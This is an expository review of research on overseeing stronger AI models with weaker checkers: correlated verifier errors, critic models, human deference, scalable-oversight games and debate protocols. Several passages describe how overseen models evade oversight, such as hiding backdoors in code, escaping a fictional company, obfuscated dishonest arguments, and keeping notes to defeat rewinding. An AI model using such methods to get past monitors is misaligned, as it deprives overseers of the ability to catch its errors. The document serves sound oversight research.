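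Repeated checks can also reject true findings. In another of Han's examples, the verifier accepts an average of 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and both rates vary from answer to answer. Precision, the correct share of accepted answers, rises from 69% after one check to a peak of 79% after five, then falls to 62% after twenty. It falls because some wrong answers pass almost every time but few correct ones do, so later checks remove a larger share of the remaining correct answers than of the remaining wrong ones. By the same formula, only 18% of correct answers pass all five checks needed to reach the peak.

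Han tested the method only on synthetic data generated from the model's own assumptions. The tests show that the estimates work if those assumptions hold, but they don't show that real verifiers have correlations near 0.3. The model also treats all checks as interchangeable, which suits repeated calls to one verifier better than a cascade of two different models.

### Whether a different model makes different mistakes

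Once the correlation is high, Han advises changing the model family or the kind of evidence instead of adding more checks. Whether a new model family is enough depends on how much language models have in common.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this on pairs of chatbot replies for which the better reply was known. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with two styles of prompt each. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. They convert such a figure into an effective number of independent judges:

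effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

For the ten judges this gives about 3.5. The number measures how much statistical information the votes contain, so it doesn't mean that three or four judges could replace the panel.

More capable judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, when one of them is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. Across all six frontier models in the study, the errors of judges from different companies were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models from Google.

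The errors of a frontier judge and a small open-weight one had a correlation of only 0.07. Given their error rates, this means the frontier judge was wrong on about 14% of the pairs of replies that the small model got wrong, compared with 11% of all pairs. This is encouraging for a cascade with a weak proposer and a strong verifier. However, the judges were comparing two replies, which is a different task from assessing a claimed flaw, and they never saw one another's verdicts. A verifier in a cascade does see the proposal, which could make its errors more similar to the proposer's.

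A panel of judges whose errors are more independent can also be less accurate. Adding five small judges to the six frontier ones doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, and a majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time. The three frontier judges from different companies reached 93.3% by themselves.

Other studies differ on how much the developer matters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models shared more errors, but reported higher correlation among models with the same developer or base architecture. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two specialized decision models and found that the two kinds of judge also shared errors, and that combining them in a cascade brought only small gains. Some of these shared errors may be correct answers scored against wrong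 reference labels, since the human raters who supplied the labels sometimes disagreed.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* gives a more favourable picture of models from different families. One model answered a question, and the researchers measured how improbable the words of that answer were according to a second model. On the exam questions in MMLU, the second model rated a wrong answer as less probable than a right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 60% when using the answering model's own uncertainty. The gap in ability hardly mattered here. Qwen-7B did better at checking OLMo-7B, a model of the same size from another family, than at checking its much smaller relative Qwen-0.5B (90% against 84%).

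On the factual questions in TriviaQA, the figure was 78% for pairs with a large gap in ability and 59% for pairs with a small one. A model of the same size may lack the same facts and so not be surprised by the wrong answer. In one pair with nearly equal accuracy, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B, the second model was more surprised by right answers than by wrong ones. The arithmetic problems in GSM8K showed no clear trend. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, and no verifier tested was weaker than the model it checked.

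### A critic from another model family

Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, used agents to look for defects in real software and technical standards. Over 31 days, they proposed about 171 security defects. Some agents then argued that each defect was real while others tried to refute it, in two rounds with more agents in the second. Surviving candidates went through a practical test where one was possible, and then to a critic from a different model family. The process rejected about 79% of the candidates.

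The outside critic made about 5 rejections, or 3% of the total, after the earlier stages had removed the easy cases. About 36 candidates survived the whole process, so the critic probably rejected about one in eight of those that reached it. In the project on libfuse, a library for building file systems, the critic also reported 3 bugs that the Claude agents had missed and found errors in 3 of 19 fixes that the agents had approved.

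These numbers fit the view that a different model family has different blind spots, but they are weak evidence for it. Agarwal ran the project alone, adjusted the process along the way and never tested it without the outside critic. Additional Claude agents did not find the 3 bugs, but another Claude critic with the same instructions might have found them, or 3 others. The study did not measure recall.

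Running the code had a clearer effect. In an early project on the encryption library OpenSSL, ten dedicated reviewers all endorsed a vulnerability that did not exist. They assumed that correctly padded data meant the program had recovered the real key, which is false for the altered messages an attacker would send. Another agent compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The program returned identical values in the two cases that should have differed if the vulnerability were real. Agarwal then made practical testing a standard part of the process.

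### When the proposal shapes the check

A verifier can accept an error it is able to detect. Han cites a study by Tsui in which 14 open models failed to catch an average of 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when they came from an external source. A gap in knowledge alone can't explain the difference, because the model and the error were the same in both cases.

One precaution is to let the verifier form its own view before it sees the proposal. In the cross-model study, when small verifiers were asked directly whether another model's answer was right, they separated right from wrong answers on MMLU hardly better than chance (52%). When they answered the questions themselves and a program compared the answers, the figure was 76%. On GSM8K the figures were 60% and 90%, but there the verifiers that answered for themselves could also work through the problem, so asking the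 question differently explains at most part of the difference.

A cascade has to show the verifier the specific claim, but it can withhold the argument for it. Agarwal showed the first reviewers only the claim when they tried to refute a defect, so that the proposer's reasoning would not influence them. In a project on the encryption library wolfSSL, three agents read the same specification and all got the byte order wrong. A more capable agent with no access to the earlier discussion noticed the mistake. It differed from the three in both ability and context, so the case doesn't show which difference mattered.

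People have the same weakness. In the first of two experiments in *Confirmation bias*, 192 people each answered four two-option questions about law, medicine or Lojban. They gave a first answer and then talked to GPT-3.5, which was right on 75% of the questions. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, so they would have done better by copying the model. Half of them had also read arguments from the model for both options. This did not significantly improve overall accuracy, but in an exploratory analysis it helped when the model was wrong.

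The second experiment gave people more time and other sources. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. Everyone first saw an answer from GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, and half also received a list of questions to research, written by the model. The group with the list scored 73%, and the group without it scored 74%. Experts who looked at the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong judged only 39% of its research suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

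After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. One wrote that nothing they had found specifically disputed the AI's answer, and concluded that it must be right. That can be reasonable in a single case. Suppose research exposes 40% of wrong answers and never contradicts a right one. Someone who starts 75% confident and finds no contradiction should become 83% confident. But their average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall to about 50%, because they would find a contradiction in 40% of those cases and drop the answer. The participants' average confidence rose instead, which suggests that they overlooked contradictions or gave too much weight to supporting details.

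Another ten people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers and also scored 73% overall. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the answers. The group is too small to show that seeing the answers lowered scores, but GPT-4's help had no visible benefit for people who could search the web. The results come from non-experts judging an old model on two-option questions, and experts might be misled less often by wrong answers.

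### Why deferring stops being oversight

In the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a model did better than either alone, which seems to contradict these results. *Confirmation bias* reanalysed the experiment's transcripts. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they were most accurate when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model. The paper suggests that participants often answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. The pattern supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because harder questions could also produce longer conversations.

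This strategy would be enough to produce roughly the scores that Bowman and colleagues reported, which were 57% for people alone, 66% for the model alone and 75% for the two together. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the other 60. They get about 55 right. The model gets 66 right, made up of 30 of the 40 that the person knows and 36 of the others. If the person answers what they know and defers to the model on the rest, the pair gets 40 + 36 = 76 right.

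Now suppose a better model is right on all 40 questions that the person knows and on 55 of the others. The pair gets 95 right, the same as the model alone, and the person accepts all 5 of its errors. The strategy worked earlier because the person knew things that the model didn't, rather than because they could tell when it was wrong. As the model improves, a larger share of its remaining errors falls on questions where the overseer defers to it.

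The explanation doesn't cover the questions about long stories. Participants could not have known those answers in advance, and the reanalysis found no link there between conversation length and accuracy. Their improvement on these questions must have come from something else, perhaps from checking the model's quotations against the text.

### Reasons to accept or dismiss

The trust premise requires the verifier to report what it sees. A verifier can fail to do this without intending to deceive, because its situation favours one verdict. *Confirmation bias* gives the example of a person deciding whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it says it is aligned, meaning that it shares its developers' goals. The model is usually right about other things, and the person's employer would probably prefer a yes.

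Other situations favour dismissal. Agarwal reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed their bug bounty after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. A maintainer who rejected every report unread would be right more than 95% of the time and save many hours.

Instructions can have a similar effect. Agarwal's agents, told to refute candidate defects, unanimously rejected a real one in the colour-management library lcms2, arguing that an attacker would need to deliver a 174-megabyte file. An agent given the opposite task looked for a smaller file and found a 4.8-kilobyte one that worked. A person had to override the rejection because the process had no automatic way to revive a candidate. The defect later received an official vulnerability number.

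Asking again would not help with a model that deliberately protects a flaw, so someone else has to recheck its rejections.

If the strong model has deliberately rejected one real flaw, a programmer who rechecks a random 30 of the 156 rejected candidates has only a 19% chance of including it. In a program of this size, the programmer could recheck all 156.

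## What weak critics find in the work of stronger models

If a stronger model wrote the 10,000 functions in the running example, it would probably leave fewer than 100 flaws, but the weak model might also find a smaller share of them. Most of the evidence on this comes from research on critics, models that look for flaws in another model's output. A critic is a kind of proposer, so the share of flaws it names is its proposal recall.

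### Critics of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained language models to criticize summaries of one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. In one example, a summary gave a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom was in a video game.

The researchers asked people to list as many flaws in a summary as they could, either alone or with eight critiques from the model. Those who saw the critiques listed about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. To check whether people were just accepting bad objections from the model, the researchers included some summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect. People found it 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the critiques, so even with help they missed it more than half the time. The writers of these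 summaries judged about the same share of objections valid in both cases (73% and 71%), so the critiques raised recall without much loss of precision.

In that experiment, one model wrote both the critiques and some of the summaries. Saunders and colleagues also compared five models of different capability. People found a flaw in more than 85% of the weakest model's summaries but in less than 70% of the strongest model's. The stronger models were also better critics, and they improved at criticizing their own summaries faster than the summaries became harder to criticize.

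A weak critic doesn't benefit from that improvement. When the researchers paired critic and author models of different sizes, critics wrote helpful critiques less often for stronger authors, even when people had found a flaw in the summary. So the stronger models' flaws were both rarer and harder to find. This is only a rough measure of recall, because it counts whether a critique was helpful, not how many of a summary's flaws the critic found. It also leaves out summaries whose flaws people had missed.

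### Sensing a flaw without being able to state it

A model may be able to tell that a summary is poor without being able to explain why. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities: generating an answer, discriminating between good and bad answers, and writing critiques. They put all three on one scale by having the model write two answers and then choosing one of them in different ways:

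- The generator's score is the average quality of an answer chosen at random.
- The discriminator's score is the quality of the answer that the model itself rates as less likely to be flawed.
- The critique score is the quality of the answer that people choose after checking a critique of each one and judging how serious the valid objections are.

Suppose the three scores are 5.0, 5.4 and 5.2. The score rises by 0.4 when the model chooses the output, but by only 0.2 when people choose with the help of its critiques. The remaining 0.2 is the gap between discrimination and critique, and it suggests that the model recognizes some flaws it can't describe.

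On summaries, the models' own ratings worked better than their critiques, and this gap did not shrink as the models improved. Ratings also worked better on a logic task, but critiques worked better on addition and reading comprehension. An advantage for ratings does not prove that the model has detected a particular flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it could instead recognize a writer's style and guess that this writer makes more mistakes.

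If every proposal in a cascade has to name a flaw, the strong model never gets to check flaws that the weak model detects but can't describe. Suppose the weak model could flag another 100 functions in the running example as suspicious without naming a flaw, and 20 of them are flawed. If it passes them on, the strong model has to search all 100, which takes 2,000 units. At its 70% rate for finding flaws without a hint, it would find 14, at about 140 units each. The original cascade uses about 390 units per confirmed flaw, so the suspicious functions would be well worth checking. If only 1 in 100 of them were flawed, the strong model would do no better than by reading functions at random.

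### CriticGPT

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) described CriticGPT, a critic for code written by ChatGPT. OpenAI trained both models from the same GPT-4 starting point, so CriticGPT was not a weak critic, but its training method and errors are also relevant to weaker critics.

To create training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. The researchers asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three tries. The contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code, using the description of the inserted bug to judge what a good critique should mention. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the contractors' ratings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Critics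 trained only on unaltered code did much worse. The researchers suspect this was because contractors agreed less often on which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. For naturally occurring bugs, all of which a person had already noticed, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. As *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) points out, these results are preferences or comparisons of individual critiques. They don't measure the share of all natural bugs that CriticGPT would find.

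Larger critics missed fewer inserted bugs, but specialized training also helped. McAleese and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many inserted bugs as CriticGPT, which was trained to look for flaws. A small model with similar training might therefore be a better proposer than one would expect from its general ability.

The models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones. A critique that makes ten claims is more likely to include a particular bug than one that makes two, but it is also more likely to include a false claim. McAleese and colleagues control this trade-off with a sampling method that makes the critic quote passages of code and comment on them. It generates 28 critiques and keeps the one with the highest value of

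reward score + bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose one critique comments on two passages and has a reward score of 1.0, while another comments on five and has a score of 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per passage, the first critique has the higher total (1.2 to 0.9), but with a bonus of 0.3, the second does (1.9 to 1.6). A larger bonus selects critiques that find more bugs but also make more false claims, and the researchers can change the bonus without retraining the critic. A large bonus probably makes sense in a cascade with a reliable verifier.

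McAleese and colleagues also gave CriticGPT's critiques to contractors, who could edit, delete or add comments. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added them. These teams wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone and invented fewer problems than CriticGPT alone, but caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT. Using people as the verifier improved precision but left recall close to the critic's own, as the cascade's arithmetic predicts.

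The critic also helped with answers that a first contractor had rated flawless, most of which were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer together with the critique, and in 24% of cases confirmed a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor rated answers first rated flawless without seeing a critique, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. The critic may therefore have drawn attention to the worse answers, as a proposer should, but its critiques could also have persuaded some contractors that sound answers were flawed.

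### A weaker critic and a second attempt

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, tested critics that were clearly weaker than the models whose answers they criticized. They argue that a model which can't solve a problem may still give useful advice, such as a suggestion to check a boundary case. The strong model answers a question, the weak model criticizes the answer, and the strong model reads the critique and writes a final answer.

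In the first pair of models, Qwen3-1.7B criticized Qwen3-8B on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest. Both models could reason at length before responding. In the second pair, Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, criticized the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 on the science questions in GPQA Diamond and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

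The table shows the percentage of questions with at least one correct final answer. An attempt with a critique uses the strong model twice, so the last two columns compare the methods when each uses the strong model 16 times.

| Test | 1 attempt, no critique | 1 attempt, with critique | 16 attempts, no critique | 8 attempts, with critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.67 | 75.00 | 86.67 | 85.00 |
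| GPQA Diamond | 50.51 | 51.99 | 83.84 | 86.36 |
| IFEval | 61.61 | 72.11 | 77.82 | 88.05 |

The critic solved only 40.00% of the AIME problems by itself, yet the strong model's accuracy rose from 71.67% (43 problems) to 75.00% (45 problems) with the critiques. Even if the critiques had corrected two answers and spoiled none, two problems would be too few to rule out chance. With 16 uses of the strong model, generating more answers did slightly better than using critiques.

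The gain on IFEval was much larger, but the critique may not have caused all of it. The strong model gets a second attempt only when there is a critique, and it might have corrected some mistakes just by rereading its answer. Jin and colleagues did not test revision without a critique.

Saunders and colleagues compared revisions that used a critique with direct revisions. The revisions that used a critique appeared better only when the model chose the best of several critiques, and the best of eight direct revisions, also chosen by the model, was possibly better still. The critic and the author were the same model in these experiments, so a different critic might contribute more.

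Jin and colleagues compared better and worse critiques for the Phi-4 pair. For each question, they used the recorded results to choose one critique from up to 16 attempts, then gave it to the strong model with each of its initial answers. Where possible, the "best" critique was one that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the "worst" was one that had turned a right answer into a wrong one.

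On IFEval, 16 attempts without a critique succeeded on 77.82% of the questions, compared with 87.99% when the strong model used the worst critiques and 90.76% when each answer received its own critique. About 10 points of the 13-point gain remained with the worst critiques. This suggests that much of the gain came from revising, but many of the worst critiques may have been ordinary, because the researchers could choose a harmful critique only if one existed.

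The content of the critiques seems to have mattered more on GPQA Diamond. With 16 attempts, the score was 83.84% without critiques, 83.33% with the worst ones and 92.42% with the best. But a critique of a multiple-choice answer can help by suggesting another option, so the result doesn't show that the critic found an error in the reasoning.

*CritICL* (2026) uses better controls to test a related method, which gives a strong model critiques of mistakes that weak models tend to make on similar problems. Generic critiques, weak models' wrong answers without critiques, and examples retrieved with shuffled labels all helped less, so the content of the critiques contributed to the gain. However, these were not critiques of the strong model's own answers.

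### Why final accuracy does not reveal recall

Suppose a strong model answers 100 questions, gets 72 right, and revises its answers after reading critiques. The table describes three critics that would each raise the score to 75.

| What the critic does | Share of the 28 wrong answers whose error it names | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a few errors and makes no false claims | 11% | 3 | 0 |
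| Names most errors but also objects to right answers | 71% | 10 | 7 |
| Writes "check your work" every time | 0% | 3 | 0 |

The second critic would be the best proposer for a cascade, because a strong verifier could remove its false claims. The third would contribute no findings. Researchers would have to list the errors in the initial answers and check which ones the critiques name to tell these two critics apart. Jin and colleagues did not do this, and they explicitly don't require the critic to identify every error.

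### Training the strong model on weak critiques

Jin and colleagues also trained the strong model to benefit from weak critiques without seeing them, using a method they call on-policy critique distillation. In each round, the strong model writes eight answers to every question, the weak model criticizes each one, and the strong model revises the answer. The method keeps an answer and its critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful.

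The same strong model then acts as both teacher and student, but only the teacher is given the critique. At each word of the original answer, training moves the student's probabilities for what comes next towards the teacher's. The updated model writes new answers in the next round, so the weak model can criticize whatever mistakes remain.

The gains lasted better on one task than on the other. On IFEval, Phi-4's average accuracy rose from 61.60% to a peak of 68.74% and ended at 68.69%. On 121 science questions held out from training, Qwen3-4B rose from 38.22% to 42.67% in its best round but ended at 39.26%. Choosing the best round after seeing these scores makes the second gain look more reliable than it is.

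The method also requires knowing which revised answers are correct. This is possible for exam questions with an answer key, but overseers usually need help because no answer key exists. The correctness check also does not show that a critique helped. An answer that was already correct passes if it is still correct after revision, so only the relevance check can exclude a useless critique.

This kind of training is closer to weak-to-strong generalization than to a cascade. It may improve the strong model's future answers, but it doesn't produce a list of flaws that anyone could check.

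### Oversight games and capability gaps

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how an overseer's chance of success depends on the difference in capability. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to escape oversight and the other tries to prevent it. For each game, every model received one rating as an overseer and another as the overseen model. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which

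overseer's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((overseen model's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

The overseer wins half the time if the two ratings are equal, 24% of the time if its rating is 200 points lower, and 9% of the time if it is 400 points lower.

Engels and colleagues measured general capability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' replies. They then estimated how much each game rating rises with general capability, allowing it to stay flat when a model is too weak to play or already plays perfectly. The last column gives their estimates for an overseen model whose general capability rating is 400 points above the initial overseer's.

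| Game | Aim of the overseen model | Effect of greater general capability | Estimated oversight success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | stay hidden among five villagers and eliminate them | both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | convince a judge of an assigned answer | judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | hide harmful behaviour in a program | authors improve much faster than overseers | 10.0% |
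| Wargames | escape from a fictional AI company | overseers improve, escaping models hardly do | 9.4% |

Success generally falls as the gap grows, but debate levels off near 50% because a judge who guesses is right half the time. Debate's 51.7% success rate is therefore barely better than chance. The debaters who criticize each other can be stronger than the judge, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also studies this arrangement.

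The estimates assume that overseers can work in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose overseers have a 400-point advantage in a game when both sides are equally capable, and each point of general capability adds one point to either side's game rating. A single stage across a 400-point gap then succeeds 50% of the time. If the gap is split into two 200-point stages, each succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. Without the advantage, two stages would succeed 6% of the time, compared with 9% for one.

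The estimates for a 400-point gap also depend on extending the fitted lines beyond the data, because the tested models were at most 274 points apart. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest authors barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers. The estimate of 10.0% for oversight thus relies heavily on the assumption that authors would keep improving at the same rate.

Backdoor Code is the game closest to the running example. The author had to add harmful behaviour to a short program without failing its tests, and to supply an input that triggered the behaviour. The overseer then read the program and judged whether it contained a backdoor. Stronger authors won more often because they wrote more backdoors that worked. Among working backdoors, those written by stronger authors were no more likely to escape detection.

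That result is more encouraging than the results on summaries, but it may not transfer to a search for natural flaws. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that a person would often find the backdoors obvious and that real attacks can span many files. Their scoring also counts only missed backdoors, so an overseer that flagged every program would win every game. In a cascade, that overseer would send all 10,000 functions to the strong model.

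### Finding errors by stronger authors

Studies of verifiers give more direct evidence on natural errors. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well models check individual steps in solutions to difficult mathematics problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each checked solutions by all three models. All three were best at identifying errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest model. As a verifier, Claude Sonnet 4 marked nearly every step as correct and could not identify errors in the stronger models' solutions. As the proposer in a cascade, it would have flagged almost none of those errors for the verifier. However, a different prompt might reduce its tendency to approve nearly everything, so the capability gap may not be the only cause.

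Similarly, in an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, one verifier missed far more of a strong model's errors than of a weak model's. The verifiers in that study also accepted nearly all correct solutions from strong models, so they may simply have approved work that looked competent.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier errors, cites a drop from 68% to 17% in the share of wrong answers that verifiers reject as the model writing the answers gets stronger. These figures almost certainly come from the same experiment. Han also cites Zhou and colleagues for the claim that stronger models' errors are harder to detect. The claim therefore has less independent support than readers might expect from the number of papers repeating it.

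*Tampered ML* (2026) may explain why critics miss flaws in polished work. Frontier models compared two designs for a machine learning experiment that were identical except for a flaw deliberately added to one, and they missed many of the flaws. They tended to favour specific details, clear procedures and conventional methods, even when these contained the flaw. A stronger author probably produces more of these features, although the study did not vary the author's strength. A critic would usually have a harder task than these models did, because it would have no sound version of the design for comparison.

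General capability is also an imperfect guide to recall. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) compared five models as code reviewers on 150 examples. Claude Haiku 4.5 found 29.3% of the bugs and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 24.8%, but Haiku had lower precision (48.6% against 55.8%). Haiku reported 199 problems and Sonnet 148, so Haiku's higher recall may partly reflect a greater willingness to report. That willingness is useful in a proposer, and Haiku also cost less than a third as much per review. But four of the five models found none of the performance bugs, such as code that makes far too many database queries, so replacing one of these four with another would not help find them.

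A direct test would have several models write solutions to the same tasks, and experts would list every flaw they could find in each solution. Critics of different strengths would then try to find those flaws. Researchers would need to report both the number of flaws and the share the critics found, because both can change when a stronger model writes the solutions.

Suppose a stronger author halves the number of flaws in the running example to 50, and the weak model's recall also halves, from 40% to 20%. The weak model now finds 10 flaws and misses 40, whereas before it missed 60. So the program has fewer undetected flaws even though oversight has become less effective.

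However, the candidate list gets worse. If the weak model still raises 160 false alarms, only 10 of its 170 candidates (6%, down from 20%) are real flaws. With its original error rates, the strong model would confirm 9 flaws and accept 8 false alarms, so precision would fall from 82% to 53%. If the stronger author's flaws were also harder to verify and the strong model confirmed only 6 of the 10, precision would fall to 43%.

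## How debate and iterated amplification divide the same work

Debate reverses the cascade by having strong models search for flaws and a weaker judge decide whether the flaws are real. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the example of a pull request, a set of code changes submitted for review. One strong model writes the code, and a second, the critic, claims that one of its functions returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model defends the function by tracing it step by step. The critic then disputes only the step where the function calls a library (code that someone else wrote). The first model cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the production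 system runs a different version. The judge can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

Each reply narrows the dispute. If every claim rests on ten smaller claims and the dispute goes six levels deep, the full argument has a million claims at the bottom, but the judge checks only one of them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei used this narrowing to prove that a judge with little computing power can settle very hard problems. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* states the result as DEBATE = PSPACE, where PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the critic always knows which of the ten claims is false.

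### Debate in the running example

If the question is only whether the program has any flaw, the critic needs to find just one. The strong model in the running example finds 70% of flaws when it reads a function. If its misses are independent, it would miss a program's only flaw 30% of the time, but it would miss all the flaws in a program with three only 2.7% of the time.

A programmer who wants a complete list needs the critic to raise more objections. At the rates assumed earlier for a full strong search, the critic would raise 70 true objections and 495 false ones. Suppose the judge hears a defence of each function and then upholds 80% of the true objections and 20% of the false ones. The list would have 56 real flaws and 99 false alarms, a recall of 56% and a precision of 36%. The cascade has a recall of 36% and a precision of 82%, and it uses about a fifteenth of the computation.

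A perfect judge would remove all the false alarms, but recall would still be 70%, because the critic did not report the other 30 flaws. The strong critic therefore sets the maximum recall, and precision depends mostly on the weak judge.

The calculation assumes that the critic can usually show a true flaw to the judge. That is easy if the dispute depends on a version number, but much harder if, for example, an encryption function uses slightly predictable random numbers and the judge would have to follow a statistical argument to see why this matters. If the judge upheld only half of the true objections, debate would confirm 35 flaws, one fewer than the cascade.

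### Arguments that neither side can untangle

The critic may also know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Beth Barnes called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, and according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, it arose in experiments without anyone designing it.

Their example is a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but there is no known way to find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater can still claim that the number is prime. It divides the possible factors, up to the square root of the number, into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. The critic knows that one of these ten claims is false but not which one, so it can only pick an interval at random. The debater then divides that interval into ten smaller ones. If it took six rounds to reach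 an interval small enough for the judge to check, the critic would reach the right one in about one debate in a million.

A program could contain a flaw of this kind, which shows up in its behaviour but can't be traced by any model to a particular function. The cascade would miss it too, since a weak proposer is even less likely to find it. But in a debate the judge has to declare a winner, so the critic's failure to find the flaw counts in favour of the dishonest side.

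One solution is to drop the step-by-step narrowing. In doubly-efficient debate, a version from 2024, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge. For the pull request, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. An honest debater can then win without unlimited computing power, but has to write far more.

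### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different solution. One model, the prover, argues for an answer. The second debater, the estimator, only estimates how likely each claim is to be true and doesn't have to find the mistake.

1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator gives a probability for it.
2. The prover splits the main claim into smaller claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims.
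4. The prover picks one of them to examine further and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for that claim, until they reach one that the judge can check directly.

The prover earns a reward proportional to the estimator's error, but only if the prover correctly predicts the direction of the error. In the last round, the protocol measures the error against the judge's verdict. In earlier rounds, it compares the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability implied by its new estimates for the smaller claims, so the estimator loses points for inconsistency.

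In the example with the secret primes, the estimator can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it will probably pick a true claim, and the estimator's probability for that claim is off by only 0.1. In the next round, each smaller interval has a 1% chance of containing the factor, so the error is only 0.01. The prover gains almost nothing by making the argument more complicated, and the estimator can win without locating the factor.

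An estimator that can assign low probabilities to many claims can also defeat some correct arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest prover's argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of being wrong when each smaller claim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, however the errors are correlated.

If a conclusion needs all of ten claims to be true, a 10% chance of error in each could make the conclusion wrong every time, because exactly one of the ten might always be false. So ρ is 10, and for a conclusion that needs 600 claims it is 600. A conclusion that rests on a majority is much more stable. If four out of six studies find that a drug works, overturning one of the four at random removes the majority, and each of the four has a 25% chance of being overturned. So ρ is 4, and it is also 4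 if 400 out of 600 studies are favourable.

Stability affects how quickly the models could learn from debates. In ordinary debate with q claims per step and d steps, a critic who picks at random exposes the flaw once in q^d debates. In prover-estimator debate, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal is proportional to ρ^d. With six claims per step, three steps and a ρ of 4, q^d is 216 and ρ^d is 64. The advantage would be larger with more claims per step, but the proven limit on the estimator's computation contains a factor of 2^(3q), which is about 260,000 for six claims and about a billion for ten.

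The guarantee against a dishonest prover doesn't require stability. An honest prover who has only an unstable argument will lose, so the protocol rejects some true claims to avoid accepting false ones. The guarantee also holds on average, not for every question. The proof constructs the estimator's strategy with a procedure that uses the true answers, so it shows that a suitable strategy exists, but not that training would find it. The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

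For the pull request, the estimator could cast doubt on the code without pointing to a bug, and the author would have to supply enough tests to overcome that doubt. This uses the kind of suspicion that Saunders and colleagues found in models that could tell a summary was poor but not explain why. It would help the programmer decide whether to accept the program, but it would not add any flaws to the list.

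### Rewinding the model

Debate also assumes that one of the two strong models argues for the truth. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* proposes a protocol without that assumption. Because the overseer runs the model, it can ask a question, restore the model to its earlier state and ask another. The model doesn't remember the first question, so it can't adjust later answers to fit earlier ones. The guarantee fails if the model can keep notes somewhere that the overseer doesn't restore.

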